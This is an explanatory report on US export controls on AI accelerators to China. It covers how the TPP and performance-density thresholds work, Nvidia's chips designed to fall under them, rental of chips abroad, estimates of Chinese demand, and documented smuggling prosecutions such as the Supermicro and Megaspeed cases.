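# The size of the banned AI chip market in China, and how a fixed performance threshold enlarges it

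## What the United States bans and how the limit is measured

Since October 2022 the United States has barred exports to China of the most powerful AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence. A seller needs a US licence to send China any chip above a set performance limit, and the government normally refuses one. Chinese companies still want these chips, and smugglers have built a trade in them. The size of that trade depends on demand and policing, and also on where the limit is set, because the ban covers only chips that exceed it.

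### AI accelerators

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and running one mostly means multiplying grids of numbers, which takes trillions of simple multiplications and additions. A laptop's general-purpose processor does a few of these at a time. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, has thousands of small arithmetic units that do them in parallel. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for these chips. Its main recent data-centre chips are the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022) and the B200 (2024).

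A single chip is of little use for building a leading model. Training, the process of adjusting a model's numbers until its output is good, can take 10²⁵ operations or more. One A100 running at its full rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second would need about a thousand years. Ten thousand of them running at full speed would need a little over five weeks. In practice they take considerably longer, because chips that share a job must keep sending each other intermediate results, and they stand idle while they wait. So developers care about how fast each chip calculates, how fast the chips can exchange data, and how many chips they can get. Export rules can restrict the first two directly, product by product. The number of chips that reach China depends on how well those restrictions work.

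### The Bureau of Industry and Security

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. Its Commerce Control List covers goods, software and know-how that need a licence for export to some destinations. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022), the rule that began the ban, gave AI chips their own entry on the list, 3A090. BIS justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, including nuclear and hypersonic weapons, in military planning and in the surveillance of its own citizens.

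"Ban" is shorthand for the licence requirement that the rule created. BIS reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", which means that it will refuse them unless the applicant makes a strong enough case for approval. A controlled chip is one that exceeds the limits in force and therefore needs a licence.

Entry 4A090 extends the control to computers that contain controlled chips, so a server with even one of them needs a licence. An industry commenter asked for an exemption for machines that hold only one such chip, where nobody is trying to evade the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the revision issued a year after the original controls, because exporters could otherwise get round the chip control by shipping the chip inside a larger product. The control also applies to chips made abroad. The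 Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and many of them never pass through the United States. BIS covers these with "foreign direct product" rules, which apply US export law to certain foreign-made goods when American technology or software was used to make them.

### Total processing performance

BIS rates a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP). The 2023 rule gives the formula:

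TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the operations-per-second figure on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied, or in the longer one if their lengths differ.

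For the A100, the datasheet gives 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The formula includes bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. The A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice as many as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by bit length gives 4,992 in both cases. Without the multiplication, the same chip would get two different ratings. When the products differ between precisions, BIS uses the highest.

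BIS calculates a chip's TPP from the theoretical peak speed that the manufacturer advertises, not the speed customers reach in practice. It counts only "dense" arithmetic. Nvidia's recent chips can skip some multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity, and the company's datasheets often list the resulting speed, which is twice the dense speed. The H100's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity. Only half of that, 989.5 trillion, counts, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

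TPP does not measure how much memory a chip has, how fast it can read that memory, or how fast it can exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia has made use of all three omissions.

### The October 2022 limits

The 2022 rule used the same product of speed and bit length, under the name "bits × TOPS". It had a further requirement, though, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of these conditions:

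- a bits × TOPS value of 4,800 or more;
- a total data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, in both directions together, to and from chips other than ordinary working memory.

BIS gave the example that a chip reaches 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The A100 was just over that level, with 312 trillion at 16 bits, and its links to neighbouring chips ran at 600 GB/s. The H100 was well above the A100 on both measures.

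The transfer-rate condition was presumably meant to spare chips that calculate fast but are hard to combine into a large machine. It also let Nvidia take a chip out of the control by lowering either its TPP or its transfer rate. Nvidia lowered the transfer rate, which weakened the chips less. In late 2022 it released the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and in 2023 the H800, an H100 with its links also slowed. Both chips did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. An H800 had a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the figure in the rule, and Nvidia could sell it to Chinese companies without a licence.

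In a training run across thousands of chips, slower links make each chip wait longer for the others. Engineers can hide part of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is in transit, and the loss is smaller still when a few chips run a finished model for its users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to the same view in its 2023 rule, writing that it had learned of chips below the 2022 limits with "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

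### The October 2023 limits

BIS published its revision on 25 October 2023, and most of it took effect on 17 November. The revision removed the transfer-rate condition from the chip control, as the National Law Review noted. The preamble is confusing on this point, because BIS told one commenter that it "retains this parameter", but the new text of entry 3A090 contains no transfer rate. A chip's speed alone could now bring it under the control, so the A800 and H800 were covered along with the chips they were copied from.

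Once the transfer rate no longer counted, BIS foresaw that a buyer who could not get one large chip might buy several small ones, each under 4,800 TPP, and connect them. To prevent this, it added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with "non-planar" transistors, in practice the modern, three-dimensional kind, counts towards the area. The new limits came in two tiers.

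The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers a chip with either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers a chip with either:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and a performance density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a performance density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

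The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and 826 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. If a manufacturer cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But the silicon would shrink in the same proportion, so the density would still be 6.04 and all three chips would fall in the upper tier. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card from 2023, is a real example. Its TPP is only about 1,940, but it has only about 294 square millimetres of silicon. Its density is therefore 6.6, which puts it in the same tier as the H100. A manufacturer can lower density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but this makes each unit of computing more expensive, which suits BIS.

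For chips in the lower tier, BIS created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. Instead of applying for a licence, the exporter tells BIS about a planned sale to China and waits 25 days while BIS and other agencies review it. If they raise no objection, the sale can go ahead. The exporter needs a written purchase order, and the exception does not cover military buyers or military uses.

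Consumer chips also face looser rules. If a manufacturer neither designs nor markets a chip for data centres, entry 3A090 does not apply to it below a TPP of 4,800, whatever its performance density. Above 4,800, the chip needs the same 25-day notification, and the fastest gaming cards already exceed that threshold.

The 2022 rule required licences for exports to China. The 2023 revision extended the requirement to a few dozen other countries, including the Gulf states and much of Central Asia, and to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever they operate. BIS cited reports of Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It would generally approve applications for most of the added countries unless the buyer was Chinese-owned, so the licence requirement there served mainly to let BIS see who was buying.

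### Which chips fall on which side

The table applies both sets of limits to Nvidia's data-centre chips. Speeds are Nvidia's figures for dense 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations a second. The B200's density is approximate because its silicon area is an estimate.

| Chip | Launch | 16-bit speed | TPP | Performance density | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
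| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Above | Above |
| H100 | 2022 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Above | Above |
| A800 | 2022 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Below (400 GB/s links) | Above |
| H800 | 2023 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Below (400 GB/s links) | Above |
| L4 | 2023 | 121 | 1,936 | 6.6 | Below | Above (density) |
| H20 | 2024 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below | Below |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 22 | Above | Above |

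Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the limits in the 2023 rule. It has the same size of silicon as an H100, with much of the arithmetic switched off. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 if their density is at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if their density is at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it falls just outside both ranges. The rule no longer limited link speed and had never limited memory speed, so Nvidia did not reduce either. The H20's links run at 900 GB/s, as fast as the H100's, and it reads its memory faster than the H100 does. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic for serving a finished model, so the H20 is much better at this than one would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on it even though it was below the thresholds.

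Nearly every threshold in these rules is close to the A100's specifications. The TPP limit of 4,800 is 96% of that chip's TPP, the density limit of 5.92 is 98% of its density, and the old transfer-rate limit of 600 GB/s was exactly the speed of its links. BIS seems to have deliberately set the limits at or just below the performance of the best chip in wide use in 2022, which was already two years old. The B200 has seven and a half times the TPP that the rule allows, and a new chip with the A100's performance would still need a licence today.

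A fixed threshold suited the policy of the time. One commenter on the 2022 rule quoted Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, who had rejected the earlier "sliding scale approach" of staying a couple of generations ahead of China in favour of "as large a lead as possible". If the limit stays the same while American chips get faster, the gap between those chips and the ones China may buy grows. In 2023 BIS promised regular reviews of the controls, including of parameters "that over time may need to be reevaluated", and said its exemption for consumer chips was meant to keep the limits from gradually covering more of them. It provided no such relief for data-centre chips, and it did not tie the 4,800 figure to a date or a moving benchmark.

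BIS still measures computing power in TPP. Its November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives Chinese companies computing power with a combined TPP above 12,000,000. The figure comes from *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This threshold corresponds to about 2,400 A100s, 760 H100s or 333 B200s. It is also fixed, so with each new generation of chips, installations will need fewer chips to exceed it.

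In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing AI chips worldwide, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, including Nvidia's H200 (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). By mid-November, however, Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

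## What "the banned chip market in China" can mean

Smuggling is only one of the ways in which Chinese companies have got American computing power since 2022. News reports and policy papers often run the different ways together, or take a figure for one as the size of another. Five quantities need separating:

- smuggled controlled chips, which reach China without the licence that US law requires;
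- lawful sales of chips below the limit, such as the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for the purpose;
- licensed sales of chips above the limit, which in practice means Nvidia's H200 in 2026;
- controlled chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over a network;
- unmet demand, meaning what Chinese buyers would spend on controlled chips if they could buy them lawfully, beyond what they obtain now.

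The lawful channels affect the size of the smuggled trade, since a company that can buy an H20 or rent a B200 has less reason to pay a smuggler.

### Sales of the H20

Lawful sales are the easiest to measure because Nvidia reports its revenue to investors. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a smuggling study by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the US ban in April 2025. Those chips had the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

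An earlier estimate gives a similar total. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wanted the H20 blocked, estimated that China already had roughly 1 million of the chips and had ordered another 1.3 million for $16 billion, or about $12,300 each. At that price, the first million would have cost about $12 billion. Nvidia's sales in the weeks before the ban could explain most of the difference between the two totals.

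The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the H20 now needed a licence for China. In the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the order came and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. These add up to about $15.1 billion over six months, close to the $16 billion of orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent that the news site The Information had reported. The advocacy group ARI (2025) quoted the $16 billion in a letter urging the Commerce Department to stop the shipments, but most of those orders were apparently never delivered.

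Doubling the six-month figure would give an estimate of $30 billion a year in lawful demand for the H20 alone. That is probably too high, because the ARI letter describes Chinese companies rushing to buy before an expected ban.

In May, Lim (2025) reported in *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'* that Nvidia would take a $5.5 billion charge over the H20. The charge covered chips in stock and materials that Nvidia had committed to buy, which it could no longer turn into sales. It came to $4.5 billion in the end because Nvidia found other uses for some of the materials. The charge measures the cost of the unsold goods, and the sales Nvidia lost were worth more. The same article gives $1.5 billion for AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, but that figure is lost revenue, so it shouldn't be added to Nvidia's charge.

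Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, and Epoch AI writes that sales did not resume. Lifting the U.S. restriction seemed at first to reduce demand for smuggled chips, as one would expect if the H20 was a substitute for them, but Epoch AI could not tell whether that demand recovered after Beijing restricted imports.

In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that its next-quarter forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China. It repeated the assumption in November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. By then it had also stopped shipping its licensed chips, so both kinds of openly recorded sales were at or near zero.

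A separate US rule may have made some H20 exports illegal. It forbids exporting even some chips below the limit to China if the buyer will put them in a supercomputer above a set performance. IFP calculated that a data centre would cross that line at about 2,700 H20s. To stay under it, the three Chinese buyers would have had to spread their 1.3 million chips over roughly 500 sites. IFP thought this very unlikely, since large AI installations work best in one place, and it argued that Tencent had probably broken the rule already. Even if IFP was right, the chips were not smuggled, because Nvidia shipped them openly under its own name and booked the revenue.

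### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company barred from importing a B200 can use one in another country. For example, it can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, run the job there and download the result. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built data centres across South-East Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

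Two features of US law made this possible. First, BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a cloud service was not subject to its export regulations, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A remote customer receives no hardware, and in BIS's view nothing had been exported. Second, the October 2023 revision required licences for Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated, but it did not extend the general licence requirement to Malaysia or Singapore. An operator there with no Chinese parent could therefore buy B200s without a licence and rent them to a Chinese customer.

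Epoch AI calls such rental "generally permitted", subject to sanctions lists and restrictions on certain uses. However, BIS now takes a stricter view of some past deals. Morrison Foerster describes the agency's statements about the legality of those deals as significant but contestable.

There seems to be no public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent in this way. Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted that BIS gave no figure when it announced new restrictions.

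One company, Megaspeed, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are alleged to have been smuggled, while Megaspeed could rent out the 86,000. Epoch AI rates the missing chips at about 2.2 H100-equivalents each. If the 86,000 are the same mix, they supply about 190,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all the H20s that China imported before the ban, though some of Megaspeed's customers may not have been Chinese.

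Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia for chips, "some of which may have been sent to China". A reader could mistake the $12 billion for the value of the smuggled chips, but much of it may have paid for chips still running in Malaysia.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS restricted rental on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment. The rule does this by controlling the chips a data centre receives, and leaves part of the 2009 position in place.

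The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP applies to the computing capacity a data centre provides to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence only if it knows that the chips are for a data centre that exceeds this threshold. Sites that share work and data as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's capacity between them. If an operator bought its chips for local customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, the control applies from then on.

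Morrison Foerster says operators who already provided this much capacity have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those who continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

Exporters need a licence for Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries that the rule added, whoever the data centre's customers are. According to Johnson, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these countries would divert chips elsewhere. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Malaysia without a licence, as long as it rents no more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers.

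A Chinese company could still rent 300 B200s in a single data centre and stay below the threshold. That is enough for a good deal of research but far too few to train a leading model. Larger customers will have to find an alternative, and some may turn to smuggled chips, which would enlarge that trade. The licence requirements for the five countries make smuggling harder, because a smuggler's front company in Malaysia can no longer order controlled chips without applying to BIS. It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

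### Total demand and unmet demand

The usual figure for Chinese demand, $50 billion, comes from Nvidia. Lim reported that Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive until November 2026, told CNBC on 6 May 2025 that China was "probably going to be a $50 billion market" within two or three years. Three weeks later Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the Chinese market for AI accelerators would "grow to nearly $50 billion". On the same call, according to the transcript *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang used the forecast figure to describe the present market, saying that "the $50 billion China market is effectively closed to US industry".

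Nvidia did not explain how it arrived at the number. It presumably means yearly sales of AI accelerators by all suppliers, including Chinese ones such as Huawei, rather than Nvidia's own lost revenue or the demand for controlled chips. Nvidia also had an interest in a large figure, because Huang was pressing Washington to relax the controls. Each of these statements came with a warning about what American companies would lose. Statements to investors carry some legal risk, which may have discouraged wild exaggeration, but Nvidia offered this one as a belief about the future.

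There seems to be no independent dollar estimate for 2026, but the market research firm TrendForce has published market shares for earlier years. Its *NVIDIA and AMD Will Face Challenges in China's AI Server Market* (2025) puts chips from foreign suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD at 63% of China's AI server market in 2024 and forecasts a fall to 41.5% in 2025, as the H20 restriction pushes buyers towards domestic chips.

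The H20 figures and the 2024 share allow a rough check on Nvidia's forecast. Subtracting the $4.6 billion of early 2025 from the $18 billion total leaves about $13.4 billion of H20 sales, nearly all in 2024. If those sales made up the whole 63%, the market was worth about $21 billion that year. This estimate leaves out AMD and Nvidia's other chips, which would raise the total, and it assumes that TrendForce's share measures spending, which it may not. Still, it suggests that the market was well below $50 billion when Huang began to use that number.

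The $50 billion forecast was reasonable. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue rose from $115.2 billion in the year to January 2025 to $197.3 billion the year after. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia took in $107.6 billion. If Chinese demand grew at a roughly similar pace, $50 billion may now be too low.

Unmet demand is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe purchases that did not happen. If the whole market is worth $50 billion, unmet demand must be smaller, because Chinese chips satisfy part of the total. As a rough illustration, foreign chips would account for about $21 billion of that market at TrendForce's 2025 share and about $32 billion at its 2024 share. Buyers with a free choice might well spend more on foreign chips, since the controls were already restricting them in both years. But some of this demand doesn't count as unmet, because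 buyers already satisfy it with smuggled or rented chips.

Unmet demand, as defined here, is what companies would buy if they could do so lawfully, and since 2025 the Chinese government has also restricted what they can buy. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing's curbs kept them from resuming. Some of the unmet demand would presumably remain even if the United States dropped its ban. How much is uncertain, because the H20 is a deliberately weakened chip and Beijing might treat a B200 differently.

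Unmet demand in China also does not translate directly into lost income for Nvidia. IFP argued in 2025 that the company could sell every chip it made, so production capacity freed by a ban would go to other customers. Nvidia's later forecast fits this argument. The company expects $130 billion of revenue in the quarter to January 2027, with no data-centre computing revenue from China.

### Chips, computing power and dollars

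Even a figure for the right quantity can mislead if the unit is wrong. The table below compares three groups of chips in three units. For the H20s already imported, the dollar value and computing power come from Epoch AI, and dividing the computing power by the H20's rating of 0.15 H100-equivalents gives the number of chips. Multiplying IFP's 1.3 million chips by the same rating gives their computing power. The Megaspeed row uses the rating of 2.2 H100-equivalents for every chip that company imported.

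| Group of chips | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s imported, 2024 to April 2025 | about 1.5 million | 220,000 | almost $18 billion |
| H20s on order, early 2025 | 1.3 million | about 195,000 | $16 billion |
| Megaspeed's imports, 2023 to November 2025 | at least 136,000 | about 300,000 | at least $4.6 billion |

Megaspeed bought a tenth as many chips as the H20 buyers and spent about a quarter as much, but got more computing power. An H100-equivalent cost about $82,000 when bought as H20s and about $15,000 when bought as Megaspeed's chips, most of which Epoch AI takes to be B200s. Whether smuggling is larger or smaller than the H20 trade could therefore depend on whether it is measured in chips, dollars or computing power.

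Epoch AI bases the H100-equivalent on arithmetic speed, which is the H20's weak point. Memory speed matters more for running finished models, and IFP rated the H20 20% faster than an H100 at that task. By that measure, the H20s in the first row were equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, eight times Epoch AI's figure. The lower figure is a better guide to how much training the chips can do, and the higher one to how many users they can serve.

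Estimates also differ in the period they cover. A flow is an amount per year, such as the chips that enter China in 2025. A stock is the amount that has built up by a certain date, such as all the working chips in China at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is a running total up to the end of 2025, and Huang's $50 billion is presumably a yearly flow, so dividing one by the other would mean little. The $18 billion of H20s covers a little over a year, so quoting it as annual sales overstates the flow somewhat.

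A running total also exceeds the stock once chips fail or their owners retire them. The difference is small for H20s bought in 2024 and may be considerable for A100s from 2020. Rental figures need even more care, because customers pay for time and the same chip brings in revenue every year. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion is the cost of the hardware, not the amount Chinese customers spent renting it in any one year.

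### Three chips

Three examples show how the categories work in practice.

If a Chinese company bought an H20 from Nvidia's distributor in 2024, that was a lawful sale of a chip below the limit. The chip counts toward the flow for 2024, and toward China's stock for as long as it works. The licence requirement of April 2025 did not make it contraband, because the requirement applied to new exports. An identical H20 carried into China without a licence in May 2025 would have been contraband.

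Suppose a Chinese company rents a B200 in a Malaysian data centre in 2025. The chip is far above the limit, but no one has smuggled it. The operator, if not Chinese-owned, needed no licence to buy it, and the rental is not an export. The chip adds to the computing power that Chinese companies can use, but it does not belong in a count of chips in China. If the operator shipped it to Shenzhen, it would count as smuggled rather than rented. Since November 2026, exporting a new B200 to Malaysia has required a licence unless the buyer qualifies for the American exemption. The chip already there may stay, but if it is part of a large installation for Chinese customers, its operator has until February to apply.

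The hardest case to classify is an A100 that a Chinese company bought in 2021. The purchase needed no licence because it predated the October 2022 controls, though it would need one today. The chip counts only towards the stock of computing power in China, along with the other A100s that arrived before the ban. It fits none of the five quantities because it was not smuggled, designed to stay under a limit, sold under a licence or located abroad, and its owner's demand for it has been met.

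Chips like this one can distort estimates of smuggling. Some of those estimates rely on what journalists find for sale inside China, and Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. If the owner of the 2021 A100 sells it to a dealer in Shenzhen, only its purchase records or serial number could distinguish it from an A100 smuggled in last month.

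## Documented cases of smuggled chips

Most of what is known about individual smuggled shipments comes from criminal cases, mainly American ones, and from journalists who have talked to sellers in China. Every estimate of total smuggling starts from this evidence.

The criminal cases vary in strength as evidence. An indictment is a formal accusation, which a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution's side. A superseding indictment replaces an earlier one, usually to add defendants or charges. A guilty plea is much stronger evidence because the defendant admits the crime in court, though the admission may cover fewer chips than the headline figure.

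The table shows the main US cases as they stood on 8 December 2026, along with the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres. Most of the chip counts come from Epoch AI. The Earthmade count is a rough calculation from the price of one order, and the Janford value is based on an assumed price of about $10,000 per A100.

| Case | Chips | Number | Value | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About half B200s | about 80,000 | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million specifically alleged to have reached China | Indictment in March 2026; one guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
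| Megaspeed | Mostly B200s | about 50,000 missing | about $1.7 billion | No charge against the company; prosecutors named it in December 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer | Nvidia chips | perhaps 8,500 | over $300 million | Indictment of the owner in September 2026 |
| Hao Global | H100s and H200s | 1,776 that reached China | at least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner in October 2025 |
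| Janford Realtor | A100s | 400 | perhaps $4 million | Charges in November 2025 |

### Supermicro

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men over servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a large Californian manufacturer that builds Nvidia's chips into complete machines. Wally Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Steven Chang ran its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the three had a company in South-East Asia, referred to as Company-1, order servers that were really for customers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025.

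Company-1's purchases totaled $2.5 billion, a figure that news reports often give as the value of the smuggled servers alone. The U.S. Department of Justice gave a value only for the servers sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. That batch included B200s and H200s, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Elsewhere in the indictment, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors say that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. If they are right, the smuggled servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

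The announcement gives no number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips, with the combined computing power of about 141,000 H100s. At the same average price, the $510 million batch would contain about 16,000 chips.

In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during a check on the buyer, and prosecutors say the equipment had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Servers of this kind usually hold eight AI chips, so 2,107 would hold nearly 17,000. That is close to the estimate for the April and May batch, but nothing published shows that these were the same servers.

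The prosecution's case has strengthened since March. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate US export controls, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, EconoTimes reports. The plea makes it hard to argue that there was no conspiracy, but it does not establish how many chips reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, and said in March that the men's actions broke its policies.

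### Megaspeed

For Megaspeed, by contrast, the figure of 50,000 chips is the gap between the number the company imported and the number Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has documented the missing chips crossing the Chinese border. Epoch AI estimates that they have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s.

Chips can be missing from a count for innocent reasons. Some may have been in storage or in transit between sites, or may have arrived after Nvidia's staff left. For a long time, the suspicion was also based only on press reports.

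On 8 December 2026, a court in New York unsealed a superseding indictment in the Supermicro case. It adds a third current defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman who is a fugitive. In *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Shao worked with Liaw and Chang to send servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military. This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

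In the new indictment, prosecutors say that Liaw asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and told Sun that the real buyer was Megaspeed. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that some of the servers were to contain Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. With eight chips per server, the order would come to at least 8,000 chips, about a sixth of the number missing. News accounts of the indictment describe the request but do not say how many of the servers Megaspeed or its customers received.

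The dates suggest that the suppliers' own checks had limited effect. Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, and Nvidia put the company on a no-sell list in June, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on the Associated Press. Prosecutors say Liaw kept working with Shao after the hold and asked him in July to order another 256 servers.

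The government now alleges that people working for Megaspeed smuggled chips, which makes it more likely that at least some of the missing 50,000 went to China. It has not charged the company or publicly confirmed the number. Megaspeed has said it is conducting an internal inquiry and runs a "legitimate and lawful business".

### Hao Global, Janford Realtor and Earthmade Computer

The Hao Global case is small by comparison but much better established. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. Prosecutors charged two other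 men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who had not pleaded guilty when the department announced the case in December 2025.

The $160 million includes attempted exports as well as completed ones. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips in this case, the number it believes reached China, based on the plea deal. At $25,000 per H100, the price implied by its figures for other cases, $160 million would buy 6,400 chips. H200s cost more, so the real total was probably lower, but it looks as though only about a third of the goods arrived.

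Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, allegedly acted as the buyer for chips bound for China. It had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes. The case involves 400 A100s, which together have the computing power of 126 H100s, so it adds almost nothing to the total. Prosecutors were still pursuing sales of the A100 in late 2025, though Nvidia had launched it in 2020.

The Earthmade case is larger. On 1 October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in southern California, on an indictment that accuses him of smuggling over $300 million worth of servers to China. An FBI official said Lui allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology to the Chinese government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU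 Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that the alleged sales took place in 2023 and 2024, and that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024.

The published accounts do not give the number of chips. Kovar describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. If each held eight chips, Earthmade handled about 8,500, which would make this one of the largest cases so far. The estimate could easily be off by 50% in either direction, since that order may not be typical.

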